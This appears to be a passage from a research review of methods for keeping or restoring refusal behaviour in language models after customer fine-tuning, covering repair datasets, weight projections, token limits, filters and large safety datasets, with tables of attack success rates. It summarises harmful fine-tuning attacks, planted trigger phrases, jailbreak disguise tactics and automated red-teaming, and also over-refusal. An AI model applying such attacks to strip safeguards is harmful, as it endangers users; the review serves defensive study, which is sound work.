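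This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the amount of harmful data makes no difference. They reported an ASR of 0.3% or less after repair with the same Llama model and the same three tasks, each mixed with 500 harmful examples. The test requests can't fully explain the conflict, because one refusal brought the ASR on StrongREJECT to 0% in the mildest case, and Li and colleagues' proposed method did so in all three cases with purely harmful data.

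A more likely explanation is that the weights had moved further. Zhang and colleagues do not state the learning rate or the number of epochs of their harmful fine-tuning, and an ASR close to 100% is a poor measure of how far the weights moved. If the weights have moved ten times as far from the aligned checkpoint, ten small updates may not bring them back. Li and colleagues also had less reason to tune a competing method carefully. Their three harmful datasets differ in content as well as size, so size may not be why the damage from 1,000 examples was harder to repair than the damage from 100.

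Even hundreds of safety examples may not fully restore a model's safety. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made chat models less safe by training them on up to 390 harmful questions with compliant answers. They then tried to repair two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, with several hundred examples from public preference datasets. They tried every combination of six training methods for the damage and the same six for the repair, and tested the resulting models on 1,900 harmful questions.

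Repair was often only partial. The most effective method overall was DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question and makes the safe one more likely relative to the other. But DPO also reduced Llama's general abilities the most, and it was no longer the most effective method when the damage came from LoRA or its memory-saving variant, QLoRA. Repair sometimes made a model less safe when the harmful training had barely affected it, as happened with Gemma, which resisted most of the attacks. This may be partly because the safe answers in a preference dataset are not necessarily refusals. A company should therefore measure the damage first and skip the repair if it finds none.

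### Over-refusal, jailbreaks and further fine-tuning

The studies making the strongest claims for repair with few examples lack three tests that a company would want. One is a test for over-refusal. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested their repaired models on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Zhang and colleagues mention over-refusal only for the variant in which they added the safety gradient directly to the weights. Their other checks, on database queries, mathematics, summaries, general knowledge and conversation, would probably not detect it. The repaired models refused more harmful requests than the originals had, so they may also refuse more harmless ones.

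Neither study reports a jailbreak test after repair. Zhang and colleagues planted a trigger phrase in the harmful data and showed that repair also worked on requests containing it, with an ASR of 0% for Llama and 18.2% for Mistral. A planted trigger is a different threat from a jailbreak, in which a user disguises a request. Guo and colleagues tested a damaged model on StrongREJECT and on requests from real conversations but give no results for a repaired one.

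They also did not fine-tune the repaired models again, as a company would when it updates its assistant with new data. The closest evidence is in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, which describes several rounds of harmful training and repair on the same model. Each round made both the next attack and the next repair harder, and the model's general abilities declined. This suggests that a repair with hundreds of examples has some lasting effect, but the researchers did not test benign updates or repairs with one or ten refusals.

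### Calculating the repair from calibration data

Some methods use data to calculate a change to the weights instead of training on refusals. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, make harmful text less probable while holding the task loss almost constant. Let g be the gradient of the loss on harmful prompts, and let H be the matrix that describes how sharply the task loss curves in each direction. The change to the weights is proportional to

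Δθ = H⁻¹ g.

Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the step in directions where the task loss rises steeply. Suppose a model has two weights, with task-loss curvatures of 100 and 1, and g = (1, 1). The formula gives a step of (0.01, 1), which raises the harmful loss by about 1.01. If the model is at a minimum of the task loss, the step raises that loss by ½(100 × 0.01² + 1²), or about 0.5. A step along g with the same effect on the harmful loss would be (0.505, 0.505) and would raise the task loss by about 12.9.

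Bach and colleagues used 306 of the 330 HEx-PHI prompts, 256 to help estimate the curvature and 50 to calculate g. They also needed two sets of at least 192 examples each from the customer's data, so the method does not suit a company that has only the finished model. The method changes only the LoRA matrices and repeats the calculation three times. The whole process takes a little over 20 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100 GPU.

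The repair method was tested on models fine-tuned on Dolly, using 382 harmful requests from AdvBench. Fine-tuning had raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.4% to 25.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0% to 24.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Repair lowered the rate to 3.0% for Llama and 1.5% for Qwen. The loss on Dolly rose from 1.2 to 1.3 for Llama and from 1.2 to 1.4 for Qwen.

Bach and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer. The original Llama model then gave harmful answers to 47.4% of the requests, the fine-tuned model to 78.4% and the repaired model to 63.0%. The repair reversed only half of the damage on this test, compared with 93% on direct requests. If the same holds for repairs with a single refusal, their ASR of 0% on direct requests overstates how much safety they restore.

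They did not measure over-refusal or fine-tune the repaired models again. When they added random changes to the weights, the repaired Qwen model stayed safe under larger changes than the unrepaired one. But fine-tuning does not change the weights at random, so the repair might withstand it less well.

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a copy of the aligned checkpoint on 500 harmful requests with harmful answers, then subtract the copy's weights from the checkpoint's. Their correction comes from this difference δ, called a safety vector, which points from the harmful copy back to the aligned checkpoint. Adding all of δ to a customized model can hurt its performance, because harmful fine-tuning changes more than refusals.

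To separate the two effects, they use 128 calibration examples, which are harmful requests with the aligned checkpoint's own refusals. For each weight matrix they record the layer's outputs on these examples and find the main directions in which the outputs vary. If the columns of U are the r strongest directions, the repaired weights are

θ_repaired = θ_customized + α UUᵀδ,

where UUᵀ removes everything in δ outside those directions and α sets the strength of the correction.

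The number of directions kept, r, differs from matrix to matrix. Let pᵢ be direction i's share of the total squared strength. The method adds directions, strongest first, until their sum of −pᵢ log pᵢ exceeds a set fraction of the sum over all directions. If three directions hold 70%, 20% and 10% of the squared strength, the first contributes 31% of the full sum and the first two contribute 71%. The rule therefore keeps weaker directions that a cutoff based on strength alone would drop.

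Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning it on 50,000 questions from Yahoo Answers, apparently with 500 harmful examples mixed in. The method raised the refusal rate on AdvBench from 4% to 100% and accuracy at sorting the questions by topic from 63% to 64%. RESTA, an earlier method that adds a safety vector without this filter, raised refusals to only 33% and cut accuracy to 25%. After full fine-tuning on Chinese medical dialogues, the new method raised refusals from 11% to 99% and lowered a measure of answer quality from 0.44 to 0.42.

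They also varied the number of calibration examples on the Yahoo task. With only 16, the model still refused at least 93% of the requests in each of three tests, but its accuracy fell to 54%. With 32, accuracy was 63% and refusals were at 99% or higher, about the same as with 512. So the calibration examples mainly preserve task accuracy, and the safety comes from the 500 harmful pairs, whose number the researchers did not vary. They report no over-refusal test, and they ran their jailbreak test on a standard Llama model that they had strengthened in a similar way, not on a repaired one.

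A provider has to prepare the safety vector and calibration set only once for each base model and can then repair any number of customized versions. Li and colleagues extend this idea with a reusable patch, a set of LoRA matrices that the provider adds to each customized model. They alternate between two steps. In the first, they train the model on a batch of harmful answers and a batch of ordinary instructions, which damages it a little more each time. In the second, they freeze the damaged model and train only the patch, on refusals and ordinary instructions, so the patch has to work at many levels of damage.

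For this they used 5,000 examples from BeaverTails and 5,000 ordinary instructions from another public dataset. The finished patch reduced the attack success rate to 0% in every test with purely harmful data and to between 0% and 6% in tests with mixed data. Task accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired model's. For the most heavily damaged models, which a single refusal had barely changed, the provider needed thousands of examples in advance but none from the customer.

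## Methods that use no safety examples

Some methods protect a model without adding any refusals to its training data. They limit how much training changes the model, drop some of the customer's examples, add a filter to the finished model, or add a safety prompt only when the model is in use, as in the GSM8K experiments. Most of these methods need an aligned checkpoint, so they can preserve the results of earlier safety training but can't replace it. Several also use harmful requests or refusals in a preparation step.

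### Smaller and flatter updates

Many companies already use LoRA to save memory, so it is the easiest protection to adopt. Guo and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning and with ASAM (adaptive sharpness-aware minimization), an optimizer designed to find weights around which the loss is flat. At each step, ASAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Before fine-tuning, the ASR was 6.2% for Llama and 7.3% for Qwen.

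| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 examples | Llama-3.1-8B, 5,000 | Qwen2.5-7B, 100 | Qwen2.5-7B, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 32.7% | 60.3% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

With 100 examples, LoRA left both models slightly safer than before. With 5,000, it still protected Qwen but not Llama. Llama's MMLU score fell only from 68.6% to 65.3% in that run, so a check of general knowledge would not have revealed the loss of safety.

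ASAM did much worse, partly because it flattens the loss on the customer's data, which contain no refusals. The comparison also puts ASAM at a disadvantage because its models took twice as many updates at the same learning rate. Guo and colleagues used batches of 10 for ASAM and 20 for full fine-tuning.

Extra safety training before fine-tuning did not make LoRA more protective. The Llama model trained on 256 extra safety examples started with an attack success rate of 0%, but LoRA fine-tuning raised it to 24.5% with 100 Alpaca examples and 58.8% with 5,000. Both rates were higher than the standard model's.

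Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that aggressive optimization settings contribute substantially to the loss of safety. The LoRA runs in *DataRx* support this, since the lower learning rate damaged safety less, though task accuracy was usually lower too.

### Limits on the opening tokens

Refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, so Qi and colleagues designed a training rule that limits how far fine-tuning can move those tokens. For token t of a training answer, let rₜ be the new model's probability for that token divided by the aligned checkpoint's. Their loss for the answer is

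Σₜ (2/βₜ) log(1 + rₜ^(−βₜ)),

where βₜ sets the strength of the limit. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient with each token multiplied by a weight of

2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ).

At the start, rₜ and the weight are both 1, so training begins as usual. As the model learns a token, rₜ grows and the weight shrinks. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable as it was, its weight is 0.48 if it is the first token, 0.02 if it is one of the next four, and 0.89 if it comes later. The model can therefore keep learning the body of an answer after it has almost stopped learning the opening.

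For Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the HEx-PHI ASR from 1.5% to 23.4%, and ordinary fine-tuning on database queries raised it to 15.4%. With the limit, the ASR was 3.2% for both, and task scores were at most 1.6 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. For school mathematics (GSM8K), ordinary fine-tuning raised the ASR only to 3.3%. The limit lowered it to 2.0% but reduced accuracy more than on the other two tasks, from 41.7% to 37.4%. The method uses only the customer's examples and the aligned checkpoint.

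PACT selects tokens by their meaning for safety instead of only their position. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, first had an aligned model answer harmful questions. At every position in its answers, they compared its next-token probabilities with those of the base model. For each token v in the vocabulary, they averaged the difference:

d(v) = average of [p_aligned(v) − p_base(v)].

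The 50 tokens with the largest differences became the safety tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten included "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant". Raising the scores of all 50 while the base model generated text lowered its ASR on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 33.5% to 0.5%. Doing the same with random tokens had almost no effect.

During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty to the task loss. At each position in a training answer, it builds a target distribution q over the safety tokens, with q(v) proportional to p_ref(v) d(v), where p_ref is a reference distribution from the aligned checkpoint. The full loss is

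task loss + 3 × average of KL(q ‖ p_θ),

where p_θ is the new model's distribution over the same tokens. Because q includes the factor d(v) and p_θ does not, the penalty is not zero even for an unchanged model. Suppose the aligned checkpoint finds two safety tokens equally likely, but one has three times the d(v) of the other. The target is then 75% to 25%, so training pushes the model toward the word more typical of refusals. PACT can therefore make a model more inclined to refuse than it was originally.

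Harmful answers in the customer's data can make the reference distribution less safe, because the aligned checkpoint is less likely to refuse once the start of such an answer is in its context. Wang and colleagues therefore combine the checkpoint's scores with those it gives when the user's request is removed. When Qwen was fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic (AG News), with harmful examples making up 10% of the data, this step lowered its HarmBench ASR from 51.5% to 10.5%. A penalty on the whole vocabulary, without PACT's refinements, left the ASR at 73%.

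With the full PACT method, Qwen's attack success rate (ASR) on the same poisoned data was 13.5%, compared with 95% for ordinary fine-tuning. Its task accuracy was 0.8 to 3.1 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning across tasks. With GSM8K, the ASR was 29.5% for Qwen, 14.5% for Gemma-2-9B and 0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama had started at 9.5%, so PACT made it refuse more than before, but Wang and colleagues report no test of over-refusal.

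Adding 500 safe examples instead of using PACT left Llama with a HarmBench attack success rate of 84.5% on poisoned AG News data, against 1.0% for PACT. This is weak evidence about good safety examples, because the 500 came from a dataset by the team behind BeaverTails, whose answers labelled safe often are not refusals. SafeGrad, which does use safety examples, reached 9.0% on HarmBench and was slightly safer than PACT on StrongREJECT.

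Customers whose data contains nothing harmful may gain much less from PACT. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen on AG News without harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning raised the HarmBench ASR only from 7% to 8%. With PACT, the ASR was 6%, but task accuracy was 88.6% instead of 90.9%. They did not test open-ended instruction data such as Alpaca, which damages safety far more. PACT also took 60% more training time and 82% more memory. It requires both the base and aligned versions of the model, as well as harmful questions to find the safety tokens, though nobody has to write refusals to those questions.

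### Projecting and averaging weights

Other methods work on the weights directly. Developers often publish a model both before and after its instruction and safety training, and the difference between the two,

V = W_aligned − W_base,

gives a rough direction for alignment without any data. Safe LoRA compares each layer's fine-tuning update with its projection onto the directions in V. If the two differ too much, it replaces the update with the projection. Suppose that V covers only the first of two coordinates and that the limit is a cosine similarity of 0.3. An update of (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6 to its projection (3, 0), so it stays as it is. An update of (1, 4) has a similarity of only 0.24, so it becomes (1, 0).

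This all-or-nothing choice may explain why Safe LoRA's results vary so much. In Wang and colleagues' tests with 10% harmful data, it left Qwen's HarmBench ASR at 95% on AG News, the same as with no defence. On GSM8K, it kept Llama-3.1-8B's ASR at 9%, but the model's accuracy was 72.9%, slightly below the 73.4% it had before fine-tuning, so the projection had apparently removed whatever the model had learned about the task. Safe LoRA's premise is also doubtful, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that the strongest alignment directions can carry harmful updates too.

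Model merging averages weights instead. The simplest version mixes the aligned checkpoint with the customized model:

α θ_aligned + (1 − α) θ_customized = θ_aligned + (1 − α) Δθ.

Averaging the fine-tuned model's weights with the aligned model's weights shrinks the fine-tuning update. For small updates, the deviation from the aligned model's refusals grows with the square of the change, so halving the update leaves about a quarter of the deviation. The task loss can change differently, so averaging may keep more of the task performance than of the damage to refusals. The quadratic rule fails for larger updates. RESTA instead adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned model. It needs no data if that vector is V, but it needs harmful answers if the vector comes from a copy trained on them.

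*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) tested several weight-space methods alongside its own, WSR-Tune. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The attack success rate (ASR) is averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, and any answer that does not open with a standard refusal phrase counts as a success. Direct requests had an ASR of 0% even without protection, so the differences come entirely from the jailbreaks. AsFT penalizes updates that stray from an alignment direction in the weights.

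| Method | ASR | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| RESTA | 10.6% | 36.9% |
| Freezing the most safety-sensitive weights | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 39.0% |
| LoRA | 25.9% | 36.2% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.3% | 31.1% |
| AsFT with LoRA | 5.3% | 19.7% |
| WSR-Tune with LoRA | 7.4% | 33.5% |

Safe LoRA reduced accuracy by five points here and by almost ten on AG News, where it lowered the ASR by less than two points. The loss of accuracy with RESTA also depended on the model. With Gemma-2-9B, RESTA reduced accuracy by about 12 points and the ASR by less than one.

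WSR-Tune changes the coordinates used to represent the model's weights, then freezes some of the new coordinates. For example, if a layer has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and harmful requests always reach it as the input (1, 1), its output for those requests is w₁ + w₂. Freezing only w₁ does not protect this output, because training can still change w₂. If the coordinates are instead the sum and the difference of the two weights, freezing the sum keeps the layer's response to harmful requests unchanged, and training can still adjust the difference to learn the task.

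Kim and colleagues run harmful requests and their refusals through the model and collect a layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix H. They decompose HHᵀ into UΣUᵀ and rewrite the layer's weight matrix W as WU. They use the gradient of the loss on the refusals to find which entries of WU matter most for safety, then freeze the top 10% and train the rest on the customer's data.

The change of coordinates contributes less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. Freezing safety-sensitive weights in the original coordinates cut the ASR from 20.8% to 9.2%. The new coordinates lowered it by another 2.3 points but reduced accuracy by 1.4 points, in runs with a single random seed. Combining WSR-Tune with safety examples in the training data gave an ASR of 9.5%, higher than with WSR-Tune alone.

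WSR-Tune does use safety examples, but to measure the model instead of training on them during customization. It may not need many. The ASR was 6.1% with a quarter of the safety dataset for the coordinates, and 7.0% with a tenth for choosing what to freeze. When the safety data came from BeaverTails questions and refusals, the ASR was somewhat worse with a quarter of the data for the coordinates (9.2%) than with all of it (7.2%).

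### Leaving out part of the customer's data

If some harmless examples do more damage than others, a company could drop the more damaging ones. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) rank examples by the length of their gradient, Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖, which measures how strongly each example pushes the weights to change. From every batch, they first discard examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average, then keep the 20% of the batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median.

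Three models were each trained with LoRA on Dolly, then GSM8K, then medical questions, then reading comprehension. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 520 AdvBench requests, averaged over the four stages and three seeds, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge.

| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random fifth | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
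| Fifth nearest the median gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Fifth with the smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

The random selection shows that using less data explains only part of the improvement. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update by shortening any gradient above a set length, also worked less well, leaving Qwen2.5 at 31.2%. Compared with using all the data, the median selection raised average task performance by 1.8 points for Qwen2.5 and 3.9 points for Qwen3, and left it about the same for Llama. Selecting the smallest gradients gave the best safety but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

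The examples with the largest gradients were mostly ordinary questions with very short answers. In an audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples near the median gradient. The aligned model would have written longer answers, so it assigned the short ones low probability. Short answers also consist mostly of opening tokens, where fine-tuning does most of its damage to refusals. It would be worth testing whether dropping the shortest answers works as well, since computing the gradients adds 51% to the computation needed for training.

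This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that narrow tasks with one-word answers often do less damage than open-ended instructions. Perhaps a fixed task format lets the model learn when to be brief, whereas Dolly mixes brief answers into ordinary conversation. A company that wants a classifier can't drop all the short answers from its training data, because they are the behaviour it wants to teach.

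Selecting examples by the direction of their gradients has been less successful. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data, and also tried a second published method. After full fine-tuning, the standard Llama model had an ASR of 52.7% with the first method and 66.7% with the second, compared with 76.2% for random examples. For the model with about 10,000 extra safety examples, the second method was worse than random selection, with an ASR of 70.6% compared with 63.4%. Bach and colleagues' method needs only the customer's data and the model, with no harmful examples for comparison.

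### A filter matched to the customized model

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the damaged model unchanged and attaches a small side network to screen requests. The network reads the model's internal states while the model processes a request, then scores the request between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the customized model answers normally. Starting every answer with a refusal prefix also requires no training, but it provides no way to let harmless requests through.

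Aliev and colleagues argue that a general-purpose safety classifier, which could do the same job, may miss failures specific to one customized model. To avoid training a new side network for every customer, they use a hypernetwork, a network that produces another network's weights. They fine-tuned copies of a base chat model on different datasets and trained a side network for each copy. The hypernetwork then learned to predict each side network's weights from the corresponding copy's internal states.

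For a new model, the provider runs a set of calibration prompts from the customer's domain and averages the internal state at the last token in each layer. If h_l(xᵢ) is the state in layer l for prompt i, and there are N prompts, the average is

a_l = (1/N) Σᵢ h_l(xᵢ).

The hypernetwork turns these averages into a side network in one pass, without further training. The side network increases the number of parameters by 3% to 4%.

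Aliev and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with 22 datasets. In each of three rounds, they trained the hypernetwork on 18 datasets and tested it on models fine-tuned on the other four. Harmful response rates fell from 19–31% to below 1% for every test model, while task accuracy stayed within 1% on average. The filter therefore rarely blocks mathematics problems or similar task prompts, but these are easy to tell from harmful requests, so they are an easier test than harmless questions that sound dangerous.

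The customer supplies no safety data, but the provider does, because each side network used to train the hypernetwork was trained on harmful BeaverTails requests as well as ordinary task prompts. The provider must also keep control of the system, because the customized model itself is no safer than before and anyone with its weights can run it without the filter.

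## What large safety datasets add

A few hundred safety examples can preserve or restore refusals only because the developer has already taught the model to refuse. Developers often use tens or hundreds of thousands of examples for that initial training. Most of the improvement on direct harmful requests comes from the first few thousand. The rest mainly help the model handle disguised requests and tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar, but only part of this benefit survives fine-tuning.

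### How much safety data developers use

Most developers keep their safety data private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 on 939,344 prompts with answers, of which 110,983 (11.8%) were for safety. About 11,000 of these came from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that are unsafe, incomplete or impossible to answer, so a model should not simply comply with them. Another 50,000 came from WildJailbreak, which includes many disguised requests, and 50,000 more came from WildGuardMix, a dataset built for the WildGuard classifier. According to *WildGuard* (2024), the training part of WildGuardMix has 86,759 items and covers harmful and harmless requests, both direct and disguised. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write new answers to the WildGuardMix prompts because a weaker model had written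 the originals.

The institute used a similar share of safety data for its later models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). Dolci-Instruct-DPO, one of the public datasets for those models, consists of pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) lists 26,706 safety pairs in it, about a tenth of the total.

Lambert and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model without the 110,983 safety examples. Its average score on six safety tests, where higher is safer, was 74.7, compared with 93.1 with the safety data. The other eleven scores, for skills such as mathematics and programming, averaged 56.5 without the safety data and 57.1 with it. A large safety set therefore did not visibly lower the other scores when there was about seven and a half times as much general data. The model without safety data was still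 about as safe as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 75.2, probably because GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote many of the answers in the general data, and some of those are refusals.

The models lost some of this safety gain in later training, before they reached any customer. After the first stage, Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on preferences between answers, and its safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and precise instructions then lowered it to 85.5. The 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 94.4 to 88.3 over the same stages. The preference stage drew on a pool of prompts that was about 15% safety data, so a large share of safety examples did not fully prevent the loss.

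### Direct requests need little data, disguised ones need the right kind

The most detailed evidence on volume comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak. To build the dataset, the researchers extracted about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots, which they grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics. GPT-4 wrote about 50,000 direct harmful requests in 13 categories of risk, and language models then disguised them by applying two to seven random tactics to each. The researchers made harmless counterparts of both the direct and the disguised requests. The finished dataset has about 262,000 requests with answers:

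| Kind of request | Harmful, with a refusal | Harmless, with a helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Disguised | 82,728 | 78,706 |

"WildTeaming at Scale" trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 150,000 general instructions, with refusals removed, plus 2,000 to 60,000 examples from WildJailbreak. The mixed sets contained equal numbers of four kinds of example: harmful direct requests, harmless direct requests, harmful jailbreak prompts, and harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The smallest mixed set had 500 of each. Other sets contained only direct requests, half of them harmful.

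The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on three tests. The 159 direct requests come from HarmBench. The disguised requests are new but were made the same way as the training data. The templates are jailbreak texts that people had written and shared, wrapped around HarmBench requests.

| Safety data added | Mixed set: direct | Mixed set: disguised | Mixed set: templates | Direct only: direct | Direct only: disguised |
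|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2% | 72.5% | 74.7% | 69.2% | 72.5% |
| 2,000 | 6.9% | 9.5% | 33.7% | 7.5% | 64.0% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% | 3.8% | 59.4% |
| 20,000 | 4.4% | 4.6% | 23.0% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| 60,000 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 14.3% | 0.6% | 57.0% |

The first 2,000 examples of the mixed set lowered the ASR on direct requests by 62 percentage points, and the next 58,000 lowered it by only four more, or seven requests out of 159. The later examples helped much more against the jailbreak templates, lowering the ASR from 33.7% to 14.3%.

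The kind of example mattered more than the number. A model trained on 60,000 direct examples refused almost every direct request but still answered 57.0% of the disguised ones. With the mixed set of 2,000, which included only 500 disguised harmful requests, that figure was 9.5%. Training only on disguised examples also weakened protection against direct requests, but to a lesser degree. With 60,000 disguised examples, the ASR on direct requests was 15.7%, about twice the rate with 2,000 direct examples.

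Adding more safety data therefore improves coverage of disguised requests, but only if the added examples are disguised. The 9.5% result also makes the small set look more effective than it is, because the test used the same tactics as the training data. The templates came from elsewhere, so they better indicate how a model handles unfamiliar disguises, and a third of those attacks still worked with the small set.

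More data did not help with every kind of harm. The ASR on HarmBench's copyright requests was 21.3% without safety data and 30.0% with 60,000 mixed examples.

These experiments also give conflicting evidence on whether the number of safety examples or their share of the training data matters more. The researchers repeated the run with 20,000 mixed examples but doubled the general instructions from 150,000 to 300,000, which cut the share of safety data from 11.8% to 6.3%. ASR hardly changed on disguised requests (4.6% and 4.3%) or templates (23.0% and 22.3%), and rose from 4.4% to 6.9% on direct requests. These results suggest that the number matters more. With 40,000 examples, however, ASR on templates was 12.3% with the smaller general set and 21.7% with the larger one.

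### Large sets without more over-refusal

Bianchi's LLaMA 7B refused more than half of the harmless XSTest questions after training on 2,000 safety examples. The model in *WildTeaming at Scale* refused 7.6% of them after training on 2,000 mixed examples and 8.4% after 60,000. Its refusals of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks fell from 8.8% to 3.2% with the larger set. Half of each set consisted of harmless requests with helpful answers, so adding data also gave the model more practice at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

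Without those harmless examples, a large volume of safety data made the model refuse too many harmless requests, as one would expect. When the researchers trained on only the harmful part of WildJailbreak, the model refused 54.4% of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% when they used all four kinds. Its ASR on disguised harmful requests was 0.2%, so measuring ASR alone would have missed the problem. *Olmo 3* reports an even more extreme case, a comparison model that refused 99.6% of the harmful requests in a WildJailbreak test but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones.

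A large collection can also fail because its answers are poor. With three older public sources of safety data added (HH-RLHF, SafeRLHF and a set of jailbreak prompts), the ASR on direct HarmBench requests was 66.0%, compared with 59.1% without any safety data. HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF contain pairs of answers with a label for the better one. The researchers suggest that the better answer can still be a bad one to imitate. The "safe" answers in BeaverTails were harmful as training data for the same reason.

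### Attacks that the training data did not include

No dataset can contain every way to disguise a harmful request, so a developer wants the training to carry over to new disguises. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a process that repeatedly attacks a model and trains it on its own failures. In each round, three automated methods try to make the model answer harmful requests, and the successful attacks are used to create new safety examples. An automated research agent then tries several training methods and data mixtures. The process accepts an updated model only if it is safer and loses no more than three percentage points on instruction following and on willingness to answer harmless requests. The next round attacks the accepted model.

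They applied the process to four open models, Qwen3.6-27B, Ministral-3-14B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Safin-1. Each model's training sets totaled about 6,700 to 27,000 examples over all accepted rounds, including harmless and general ones. They tested generalization with X-Teaming, a method not used in any of the training attacks, in which several language models plan an attack together and adapt it over a conversation of up to seven turns. On 159 harmful goals, the average ASR fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of four leading models tested for comparison, had an ASR of 56.7%.

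| Model | X-Teaming ASR before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5% | 17.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7% | 37.7% |
| Safin-1 | 64.8% | 43.4% |

This is good evidence that training on varied attacks helps against a kind of attack absent from the training data, although at an ASR of 31.5% many attacks still succeed. Over-refusal changed little. The share of harmless XSTest questions that the models answered fully rose by two to three points for Qwen and DeepSeek and fell by 2.8 points for each of the other two. Ministral lost about five points on a test of scientific reasoning.

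The results do not show how much of the gain came from the amount of data, because Zheng and colleagues changed the attacks, the training method and the data together. In one recorded case, they expanded a Qwen training set from 1,022 to 4,092 examples, and the attack success rate on a test of attacks against the model's reasoning rose from 16% to 26%. They had also changed the mixture and the length of training, so the extra examples may not have caused the increase. Twenty further steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded safe answers to harmful requests and full answers to harmless ones, lowered the rate to 4%.

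### What survives customization

Customers fine-tune a model after the developer has tested it. Guo and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with 256 and about 10,000 extra safety examples, then fine-tuned each version in the same way on harmless Alpaca examples. The table gives the ASR on HEx-PHI before and after this fine-tuning, with the standard models for comparison.

| Model and customization | Standard | 256 extra | 10,000 extra |
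|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama, full fine-tuning on 100 | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama, full fine-tuning on 5,000 | 71.2% | 74.8% | 67.6% |
| Llama, LoRA on 100 | 2.4% | 24.5% | 11.0% |
| Llama, LoRA on 5,000 | 44.8% | 58.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, before | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning on 100 | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning on 5,000 | 57.9% | 69.4% | 57.6% |
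| Qwen, LoRA on 100 | 4.5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen, LoRA on 5,000 | 9.1% | 21.2% | 16.7% |

The larger set left the models safer than the smaller one in seven of the eight comparisons, by as much as 28 points for Llama after LoRA on 5,000 examples. But even with forty times as much safety data, the ASR was about 60% or more after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. None of these differences showed before customization, when the ASR was 0%.

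More surprisingly, the models with 256 extra examples were usually less safe than the standard models, and even 10,000 extra examples improved safety in only five of the eight cases. Guo and colleagues do not explain this. A little added safety training may make a model more fragile even when it reduces the ASR to zero.

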